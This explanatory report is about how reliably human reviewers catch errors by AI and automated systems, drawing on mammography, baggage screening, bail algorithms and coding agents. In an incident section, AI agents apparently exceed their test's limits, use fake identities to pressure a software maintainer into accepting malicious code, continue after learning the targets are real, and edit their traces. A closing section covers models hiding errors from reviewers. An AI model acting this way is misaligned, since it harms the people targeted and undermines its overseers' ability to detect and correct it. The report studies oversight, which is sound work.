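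The test in the Swedish study overstated how well radiologists detect cancer in real use. The test readers missed 19% of cancers, while the original screeners had missed 39%. The test readers also recalled far more women, including healthy ones. Their d′, which measures how well people tell bad cases from good ones, was about 1.3, compared with 2.4 for the original screeners. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and became readier to recall. That does not explain the lower d′. One possible reason is that the original screeners could see biopsy histories and any symptoms the woman had reported, while the test readers could not.

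The detection rate in a test can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use, and there is no standard way to correct for the difference.

### Can a test pick out the weak reviewers?

A test can fail to show even which reviewers are better than others. Miglioretti and colleagues ranked each radiologist on the test and in the clinic, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 for detection (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.36) and 0.14 for false alarms. A hospital that retrained the radiologists with the lowest test scores would often have picked the wrong people.

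Tests with a mix of cases closest to real screening predicted real performance better. When only 15 of about 110 women had cancer and many of the cancers were hard to see, the correlation for detection rose to 0.46 (0.16 to 0.69). In tests with 30 cancers, it was close to zero. Easy cancers probably don't separate good readers from poor ones because nearly everyone finds them. Miglioretti and colleagues are less sure why fewer cancers would help, and the comparison rests on only 36 scores from the harder, low-prevalence tests and 26 from the tests with more cancers.

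Chance also weakens these correlations. A radiologist whose true detection rate is 70% will often score 58% or 82% on a test with 15 cancers. The clinical records are noisy too, because they average only 26 cancers per radiologist over three years. If true detection rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each radiologist was exactly as good on the test as in the clinic, the two scores would still correlate at only about 0.54. A weak correlation therefore partly reflects a test that was too short, but the hospital still has to use those scores to decide whom to retrain.

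### Two generations of computer aids

The US Food and Drug Administration relied on promising studies with test sets when it approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. This software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, radiologists used it for 74% of American mammograms by 2008.

The results in clinics were disappointing. At seven facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by nearly 20%. The detection rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this wasn't statistically significant. Only 156 women had cancer after the change, so the data couldn't rule out a useful benefit. After larger studies, such a benefit looked much less likely. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms that found slightly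 more false alarms and no change in detection. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) then examined more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The software improved none of the measures in that study, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

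At least one test set had already shown signs of this problem, so it was not simply a failure of test results to carry over. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. With it, their detection rate rose from 32% to 42%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 24%. These rates give a d′ of 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it, which means the radiologists had become readier to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer. The raw figures from the seven facilities show the same pattern, with a d′ of about 2.1 both before and after.

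The test therefore predicted the kind of change correctly but not the levels, which the detection rate alone would not have shown. A company that tests a warning system for its reviewers should expect the detection rate alone to be similarly misleading, because more warnings will nearly always lead reviewers to catch more errors.

Newer AI has done better in a trial in real screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection just missed statistical significance. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that, across about 106,000 women,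 AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers and standard reading found 73.8%, so the share of cancers missed was about a quarter lower with AI.

The software in the MASAI trial was much better than the software that gave disappointing results in the 2000s, and it was used differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that it sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also marked suspicious areas. This directed the radiologists' attention to where cancers were most likely. MASAI was also a randomised trial, while the earlier studies were before-and-after comparisons.

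A reader study could easily have suggested the opposite. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, adding AI lowered the detection rate from 81% to 75% and cut false alarms from 33% to 14%. The AI was set up for ordinary screening and on its own would flag 69% of these cancers and 4% of the healthy women. The radiologists moved towards those rates, which for them meant recalling fewer women. The original screeners, who caught 61% of the cancers, would presumably have recalled more. If so, the same AI would lower detection in the test and raise it in the clinic, and the test would lack even relative validity. The Swedish trial doesn't confirm this explanation, because the two studies used different AI systems and ways of working, but its result is what the explanation predicts.

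The trial measured how many cancers the radiologists and the AI found together, which is what patients care about. It doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so it is limited as evidence about oversight. A hospital with a different AI or a different way of dividing the work also can't assume it will get the same benefit.

### People miss what they rarely see

In nearly every oversight test, the targets people search for appear at a different rate than in real use. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, while laboratory searches often include a target half the time. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

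Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants in that task missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see, but participants had learned that "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

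*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect. Rarity had no significant effect on d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. The average is probably too high, since smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion. But the prediction interval for a new study, 0.10 to 3.50, is entirely above zero, so the direction of the effect seems secure.

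These results give a rough idea of what could happen at the company with the AI agents. Suppose its reviewers' detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5% came from a test in which half the actions were harmful. At work, one action in 1,000 is harmful. If their readiness to object falls by as much as it did in Wolfe's experiment, while their d′ stays the same, the rates become:

| | Test, 50% harmful | Work, if readiness falls as in Wolfe's experiment |
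|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 46% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions missed per day | 2 of 10 | 5 or 6 of 10 |
| Harmless actions blocked per day | about 500 | about 50 |

The company would probably be pleased at first, because its reviewers would block a tenth as many harmless actions. But they would also let through nearly 2,000 harmful actions a year instead of 730. The real shift could be smaller or larger, because Wolfe's rarest targets were ten times as common as the harmful actions here, and searching an image is different from reading a command.

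Experts also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in radiologists and US airport security officers, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Miglioretti and colleagues describe the study that comes closest to real work, in which Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms with cancer to a clinic's normal workload slowly enough to keep prevalence at about 1%. Six radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when the same mammograms appeared in a test where half the cases were cancers. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. It also may not fully explain the miss rates of up to 95% that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites for real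 baggage screeners.

Some studies of experts have not found the effect. Miglioretti and colleagues cite an experiment by Gur and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read chest images at five levels of prevalence, with no effect on their performance. But Gur's team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which describes how well people separate abnormal images from normal ones across all levels of readiness to object. A change in readiness alone leaves that area unchanged, so this result doesn't contradict the others. In a later analysis, radiologists were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer. This is harder to reconcile with the other results because the low-prevalence effect predicts the opposite.

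Feedback may account for some of these conflicts. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger by about 0.97 standard deviations in experiments where people learned after every case whether they were right. They also describe experiments in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups were less ready to report a cancerous cell when such cells were rare. Without feedback, rarity had no significant effect on either group. A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. Without it, they may take their long run of "nothing there" answers as a sign that they are missing things.

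Immediate feedback may not improve reviewers if nearly all of it confirms that their approvals were correct, because it could also teach them to approve everything. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, and only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted long stretches of rare targets without feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Neither having two people search together nor forcing people to slow down helped.

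The simplest precaution when designing a test is to make errors about as rare as they are in real use. The drawback is that each reviewer then sees very few errors.

### When a result shrinks at scale

If a safeguard works less well in use than in published research, a comparison from behavioural policy suggests checking whether the published effects were inflated before concluding that the research setting was unrealistic. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos studied "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter to get more people to take up a benefit. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two large US nudge units, the average was 1.4 points.

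DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, explains about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points. They attribute most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudges tested. On these figures, most of the apparent loss at scale arose because published studies had overstated the effects.

Inflated estimates from small studies and unrealistic test settings need different remedies. Making a simulator more realistic won't correct an inflated estimate, and repeating an unrealistic test with 1,000 people will make the result more precise without making it apply to real use. The company can tell the two problems apart by first repeating the original test with a large sample and then measuring the same effect at work. A smaller effect in the repeat suggests that the original estimate was inflated, while a drop between the repeat and the workplace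 suggests that the test setting was the problem.

### Simulated people

Recruiting hundreds of reviewers is expensive, so researchers have started to ask whether language models can stand in for them. The model is given a description of a person and asked to answer as that person would. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The model often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

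*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much simulations exaggerate experimental effects. The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them complete surveys and five experiments. They then had a model imitate each person. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations based only on facts such as age and gender overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding the interviews and surveys reduced the factor to 4.9.

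An error of that size would lead a company to plan far too small an experiment. If a new approval screen improved reviewers' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a simulation that inflated this effect by a factor of 4.9 would suggest that 18 people per group were enough. A test that small would have about a 9% chance of detecting the real effect. The company would need 394 people per group to detect it reliably.

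The simulations looked better at ranking effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and human effect sizes across the five experiments. Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to find the most promising of many designs. But five experiments are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also warns that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that researchers can find out how much coarser only by comparing them with human results. The simulations also didn't always get the direction of an effect right. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations), while simulations based on demographic facts showed a significant positive effect and those based on surveys showed a significant negative one.

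The simulated people in Park and colleagues' study were too alike, so a test with them would understate how much reviewers differ. In economic games they also behaved more like rational money-maximisers than the real participants did, and richer descriptions didn't correct this. Automation bias is a departure from rational behaviour, so a simulation that understates such departures could hide the bias the test is meant to detect. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o didn't reproduce people's biases and added some of its own.

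A simulated reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, especially if both run on similar models, and unlike a human, it doesn't get bored when little is happening. A company could reasonably use simulated reviewers to narrow twenty screen designs to three, but not to estimate how often human reviewers miss problems.

### When a simulator is the best evidence available

For rare and dangerous failures, real use often can't provide the evidence. No airline would test its pilots by disabling a sensor on a flight full of passengers, and waiting for real failures takes too long. Even in breast screening, where cancer isn't especially rare, a radiologist sees an average of only 26 cancers over three years. One who found all 26 could claim only that their true miss rate was probably below 11%. If an AI agent deletes a customer database once in a million actions, a company that runs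 10,000 actions a day will see this about once every 100 days. To show that its overseer probably misses fewer than 1% of these deletions, the company would need 299 cases with no misses, which would take about 82 years.

Simulators are also better than predictions made on paper. In the International HRA Empirical Study, analysts used various human reliability analysis methods to predict how often crews of nuclear plant operators would fail at particular steps in an emergency. Researchers then compared the predictions with crews' performance in a simulated control room at Halden in Norway. Estimates for the same step often differed by a factor of ten or more between teams of analysts, so a safety case that relied on one estimate would have depended heavily on which team made the estimate. However, the study did not test the predictions against real emergencies.

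A company can make a simulated test much more informative by copying the conditions that have mattered elsewhere. Reviewers should see the same information on their screens as they do at work, and some of the errors should be hard to catch. To keep errors rare, the company could give each reviewer a full simulated day of 1,000 actions, only one of them harmful. If 299 reviewers all caught it, the upper limit on the miss rate under simulated conditions would be 1%. The calculation would not need to allow for clustering by reviewer, because each reviewer would see only one harmful action. The test would take about 2,500 hours of reviewers' time.

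The company would then need to know how far simulated conditions differ from real ones. It can measure this using less serious errors that are common at work or can be safely planted there. If reviewers catch 90% of wrongly addressed emails in the simulator but only 70% at work, the company has no good reason to assume that its simulator results for database deletions are accurate. It also can't correct those results by subtracting 20 points, because people may be more careful when more is at stake.

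A bad result in a simulator can be more informative than a good one. Suppose reviewers know they are being tested and have all the information they would have at work. If they still miss one dangerous action in five, the company has strong reason to expect trouble in real use. Catching every one would show only that they can do so when they expect a problem.

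## What records, field trials and incidents show

Records of real use don't have the problem that a test may differ from ordinary work, but they usually don't include the correct answers. For example, a log records that a reviewer approved an output but not whether the output was right.

### What an override rate can rule out

The commonest record is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject or change. Some companies report the approval rate instead, which is the same figure subtracted from 100%. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 500. Another doesn't read anything and overrides 500 at random:

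| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 500 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Override rate in the log | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 5% |

The two logs look the same because the override rate mixes two different things:

override rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate.

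Even if the company knows the prevalence, that leaves one equation with two unknowns. Setting a target for overrides doesn't solve the problem, since the random reviewer would meet it with no effort.

An override rate can still prove that oversight is bad. The detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate, so if an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override only 1% of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of its errors. A higher override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, because reviewers who override 5% of outputs could be rejecting only correct ones and missing every error. To measure the detection rate, the company needs to know the correct answer for at least some outputs, which it can learn by planting errors, rechecking a sample or waiting to see what happens.

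### Planting errors in live work

Airports have planted fake threats in live work for decades. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners get a message when they catch or miss a fake, and also when they raise an alarm with no fake on the screen. The paper recommends using a large library of representative items and pooling the results before judging anyone, since a score based on only a few fakes would be too imprecise.

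A projected image tests only the person at the screen, so testing the whole checkpoint requires someone to carry a fake weapon through it. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This is probably the source of the 95% miss rate sometimes cited for baggage screeners, although the tests also covered scans and searches of passengers. With 70 attempts, the confidence interval for the miss rate is about 88% to 99%, so even a small test can show that checkpoints are unreliable when the miss rate is this high.

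The company with the AI agents could plant ten fake harmful actions a day among the 10,000 real ones, set up so that nothing runs if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers would face 300 in 30 working days. If they caught them all, the upper limit on their miss rate would be about 1%, before any allowance for clustering. This would add five minutes of work a day, compared with 2,500 hours for a separate simulation of the same size. The company could then also use its override log to estimate the false alarm rate, since harmful actions are so rare that nearly all overrides are false alarms. The detection rate would come from the planted actions.

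The main weakness is that reviewers learn to recognise the plants. A projected gun may float at an odd angle, and a fake command may always use the same invented customer. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of the plants as fakes and catch 95% of those, but catch only half of the rest, which they treat like real errors. The company would measure a detection rate of 77% when the rate for real errors is 50%. It can check for this by asking people who know the work to pick out the plants from a mix of plants and real errors. If they do better than chance, the reviewers probably can too. A detection rate that rises for old plants but not for newly written ones is another warning sign.

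Planting also changes the reviewers' job. Ten plants a day would double the share of actions that are harmful or look harmful, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and reviewers who expect a test may stay more alert. That is a benefit, but a company that tests its reviewers this way for a month and then stops can't assume that they will keep catching the share they caught during the test. Plants can also contain only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

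### A blind second review

Checking a random sample of outputs again can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. A second reviewer judges the sample, and somebody investigates the cases where the two reviewers disagree. The sample must include outputs that the first reviewer approved, because the missed errors are among them. The second reviewer must not see the first verdicts, because seeing them can influence the second judgment just as an AI's advice does.

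Radiology gives an idea of how much disagreement to expect. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation*, had three experienced radiologists reinterpret 60 scans, half of which they had originally read themselves, without seeing the original reports. They disagreed in a major way with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%. Three radiologists are too few to give a figure for the profession, but the result shows that a second opinion can't serve as ground truth. When two readings disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and a third person with more time or better information has to find out which.

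Re-review takes a lot of work when errors are rare. The company's reviewers approve about 9,490 actions a day, two of which are harmful. A random daily sample of 1,000 approved actions would include a harmful one about every five days, and a second reviewer with a detection rate of 80% would find one about every six. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the second reviewer would also object to about 300 harmless actions over those six days, and somebody would have to investigate each one. The company can reduce this work by sampling risky actions, such as deletions, more heavily than routine ones and weighting the results to correct for it.

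Re-review also tends to underestimate the first reviewer's miss rate, because both reviewers may miss the same things. In the earlier example, every reviewer misses the 5% of harmful actions that look harmless and about 5% of the rest, so the true miss rate is nearly 10%. But the first reviewer missed only about 5% of the harmful actions that the second catches, so the company would report about half the true rate. The second reviewer needs to see something the first didn't, such as what the command did to the files.

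### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes later events reveal whether a decision was right. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, counted cancers that appeared between two screenings, which showed what radiologists had missed. Such follow-up needs no planted errors or second opinions, and it measures the harm people care about. But it is slow, and it works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the decision.

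It also has a gap that waiting longer won't fill. The company can see whether an approved action caused harm, but it can never learn what a blocked action would have done. It can therefore count misses but can't tell justified blocks from false alarms, and it needs the number of justified blocks to calculate the detection rate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the reviewer's decisions determine which cases get a label.

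A trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how randomisation can partly solve this problem. At a first hearing, a judicial officer decides whether an arrested person may go home on a signature or must deposit cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the officer saw the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the trial the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

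*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved if they had been released on a signature. But because the hearings were randomised, the groups with and without the recommendation should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released, U in every 1,000. If the officer releases 560 of these people on a signature without the recommendation and 550 with it, then the officer imposes unnecessary bail on U − 560 people without it and U − 550 with it. The difference is 10 whatever the value of U. The trial can therefore show whether the recommendation made decisions better or worse, though not how good the decisions were in either group. This works only if the recommendation affects behaviour solely through the decision, so the officer mustn't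 tell arrested people what the algorithm predicted.

### What the recommendation changed

The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' 2024 preprint give these shares:

| Share of cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail, officer accepted a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
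| Algorithm recommended a signature, officer set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The officer disagreed with a quarter of the algorithm's advice when it was shown (right-hand column) and even more often when it was hidden (left-hand column). Most of the "overrides" were cases in which the officer and the algorithm would have reached different decisions anyway, so the right-hand column alone would give a false impression of close scrutiny. An ordinary log doesn't record what the reviewer would have decided without the advice, so it can't be used to tell a reviewer who weighs the advice from one who ignores it.

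Showing the officer the algorithm's recommendation didn't significantly change the share of wrong decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. They also looked separately at cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, and found no sign that the officer had become better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The officer did better than the algorithm would have done alone. No hearing was left to the algorithm, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have performed. That range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the officer did, whether or not the officer saw its advice. Replacing the officer with a large language model also gave worse results. This is field evidence that a person can improve on an algorithm, but it is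 weaker evidence that the officer was checking the algorithm, because the officer did about as well without seeing its advice. The paper describes the same officer deciding cases in both groups, which makes the comparison fair but means that it can't show how other officers would do.

The final results were no more encouraging about the advice. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that officers moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a high score for new crime (5 out of 6), 45% got a signature bond when the officer saw the score, compared with 58% when the officer didn't. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, and the groups didn't differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

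Griffin and colleagues conclude that the system "simply had no effect", but they don't give a confidence interval that would show how large an effect the trial could have missed. Their own best guess at the cause suggests that it could have missed nearly anything. They estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. In the interim data, the recommendation shifted about 5.6% of decisions. If those decisions were spread evenly across everyone arrested, new crime could change by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and a trial would need roughly 340,000 hearings per group to have 80% power to detect that. An unchanged outcome is therefore poor evidence about the quality of review when the decision itself barely affects the outcome. (They also suspect that the scores didn't predict risk well in Dane County.)

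Other courts seem to show a similar pattern. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice and finds that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When reviewers lose practice

A detection rate measured this year may not hold next year. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay able to oversee an AI by practising, and that the AI now does the work that gave them practice. If so, an oversight mechanism could weaken gradually without anyone changing it, and it would be weakest at handover, when the reviewer has to work without the AI.

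The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The study looked at examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, and compared the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

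| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | about 25% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It fits the idea that doctors who get used to the AI pointing out polyps search less carefully without it.

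But nobody randomised when the AI arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have had less time for each patient. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months. The last row of the table supports this caution, because even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived. That gap could be due to chance, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain it more readily than a loss of unaided skill.

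The interval is also probably too narrow. It matches one calculated as if all 1,443 patients were independent, but only 19 doctors examined them.

These objections cast doubt on the size and cause of the effect, but they don't show that doctors' skills last. The study measured how well doctors find adenomas unaided, not how well they catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital could get better evidence by introducing the AI at randomly chosen times in different departments and testing doctors without the AI every few months. If their unaided detection rate fell, the hospital would know before an AI breakdown forced it to rely on them.

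### Watching developers supervise agents

Override logs also can't show whether anybody was looking. Two recent studies examined how software developers supervise AI agents that write code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company, in the summer of 2025. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They relied mostly on review afterwards, and they had found ways to make it quicker:

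- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's own summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used tools or languages they didn't know.

One developer had released a feature written in a programming language learned within the previous month, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But another insisted on understanding and approving every line.

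Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work with their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers alternated between monitoring the agent and waiting. While waiting, some started another agent on a different task, and one described watching YouTube. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, in which some developers reported having a second agent do the review, or leaving agents to run for days.

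The threads also show how the shortcuts can fail. Developers complained that agents changed the agreed criteria or added work that wasn't in the plan. When that happens, a good plan proves little about the code. Tests written by the agent may also prove little, because it may build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code. Two agents that agree may share a blind spot, like two human reviewers who use the same uninformative screen.

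Neither study measured how many errors the developers missed. A developer who watches videos while the agent works may still catch every error at the end. The samples were small and the researchers picked the Reddit threads with the most talk of supervision, so the studies can't show how common each habit is. They still bear on which safety claims are plausible, because some of the observed developers looked away even though they knew researchers could see their screens. Reviewing code afterwards can stop a bug from reaching customers, but it can't restore a database that the agent deleted along the way. A company that claims a person will stop its agents in the middle of a task therefore needs evidence that somebody is watching at that moment.

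### One death and one catch

The best-known evidence about human oversight often comes from its worst failures and most dramatic successes. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

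This one failure refutes any claim that a person at the wheel will always step in. The investigation also found that the mechanism failed because the operator, who had working brakes and the authority to use them, didn't notice the danger. The Board also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly. Cameras filmed them, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and some months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other companies can learn from these findings without knowing how often operators fail.

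The crash can't provide a miss rate, because that requires the number of dangerous moments in which operators had to act. *The New York Times* reported shortly afterwards that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, so operators must have taken over very often. Many of those interventions were probably minor, and hardly any made the news. If operators have a 99.9% chance of catching each of 1,000 dangerous moments, they still have a 63% chance of missing at least one. One death therefore doesn't show whether operators were nearly always alert or rarely alert.

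*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills. The AI agents were deliberately given internet access and ran without some of their usual safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

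The person who raised the alarm wasn't part of any oversight mechanism that AISI had designed, so this incident doesn't prove that human review works. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who noticed the code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts controlled by the agent argued with him, and he began to doubt his judgment. He then examined the code in an isolated environment, with help from Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. AISI learned of the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, up to three days after the behaviour began. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

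One catch proves little, because the earlier formula for a clean test, with n = 1, gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05, or 95%. Even that limit assumes somebody chose the case in advance. People publicise a catch because it succeeded, while a reviewer who approves malicious code may never find out. The catch does show that an alert person with time and a safe way to test the code can stop such an attempt, even under pressure. A company could try to copy those conditions.

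In the incident, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% interval would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that a mistake in the instructions had made the task very hard, perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. These figures don't measure how often human reviewers would catch such actions.

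Constantin also reports that Mythos 5 continued after it was told that its targets were real, so a reviewer's objection won't necessarily stop an agent. Investigators can't always rely on the traces an agent leaves, either. After people challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that independent records became important for this reason. A company that wants to use its logs as evidence should store them where its agents can't change them.

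Developers can estimate the total number of incidents by searching old records for ones that nobody noticed. After four other incidents in which Claude reached the internet during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Such a search is much better than waiting for someone to notice an incident. But finding all four known cases is consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%, and all four came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been alike. Planting a few hundred varied fake incidents among the transcripts would show much more precisely how many real ones the search could have missed.

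## What AI developers' tests show about overseeing advanced models

The methods described so far depend on somebody knowing the right answer. A cancer that a radiologist misses shows up later, and a company that plants a harmful action knows it is harmful. Advanced AI models increasingly do work for which nobody has the answer ready, and they do it faster than people can read it.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. On average, that leaves at most ten minutes of human attention for each hour of agent work, even if employees do nothing else. Non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce.

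More reviewers could solve the problem of speed, but they can't catch errors that none of them knows enough to recognise. Suppose an agent uses a statistical method that looks reasonable but is wrong for the data. A reviewer who doesn't know the method can't recognise the error, however long they look. If the second reviewer in a blind review doesn't know the method either, the company's records will show two approvals of a flawed analysis.

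### Errors that aren't a random sample

Because a miss rate is an average over the errors in a test, it predicts the miss rate in use only if the errors in use are of similar kinds. With an advanced model, they may not be. A model that understands what its reviewers look for could choose or hide its mistakes accordingly. Training can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't intend it, because developers often train models on human approval, which discourages the errors people catch and leaves the ones they miss.

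Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 950 are plain and 50 are subtle. Reviewers miss 2% of the plain errors and 90% of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the model until it no longer makes any of the errors the reviewers caught, and the same reviewers check the rest again:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 950 | 19 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
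| Errors that reviewers miss | 64 | about 41 |
| Miss rate | 6.4% | 64% |

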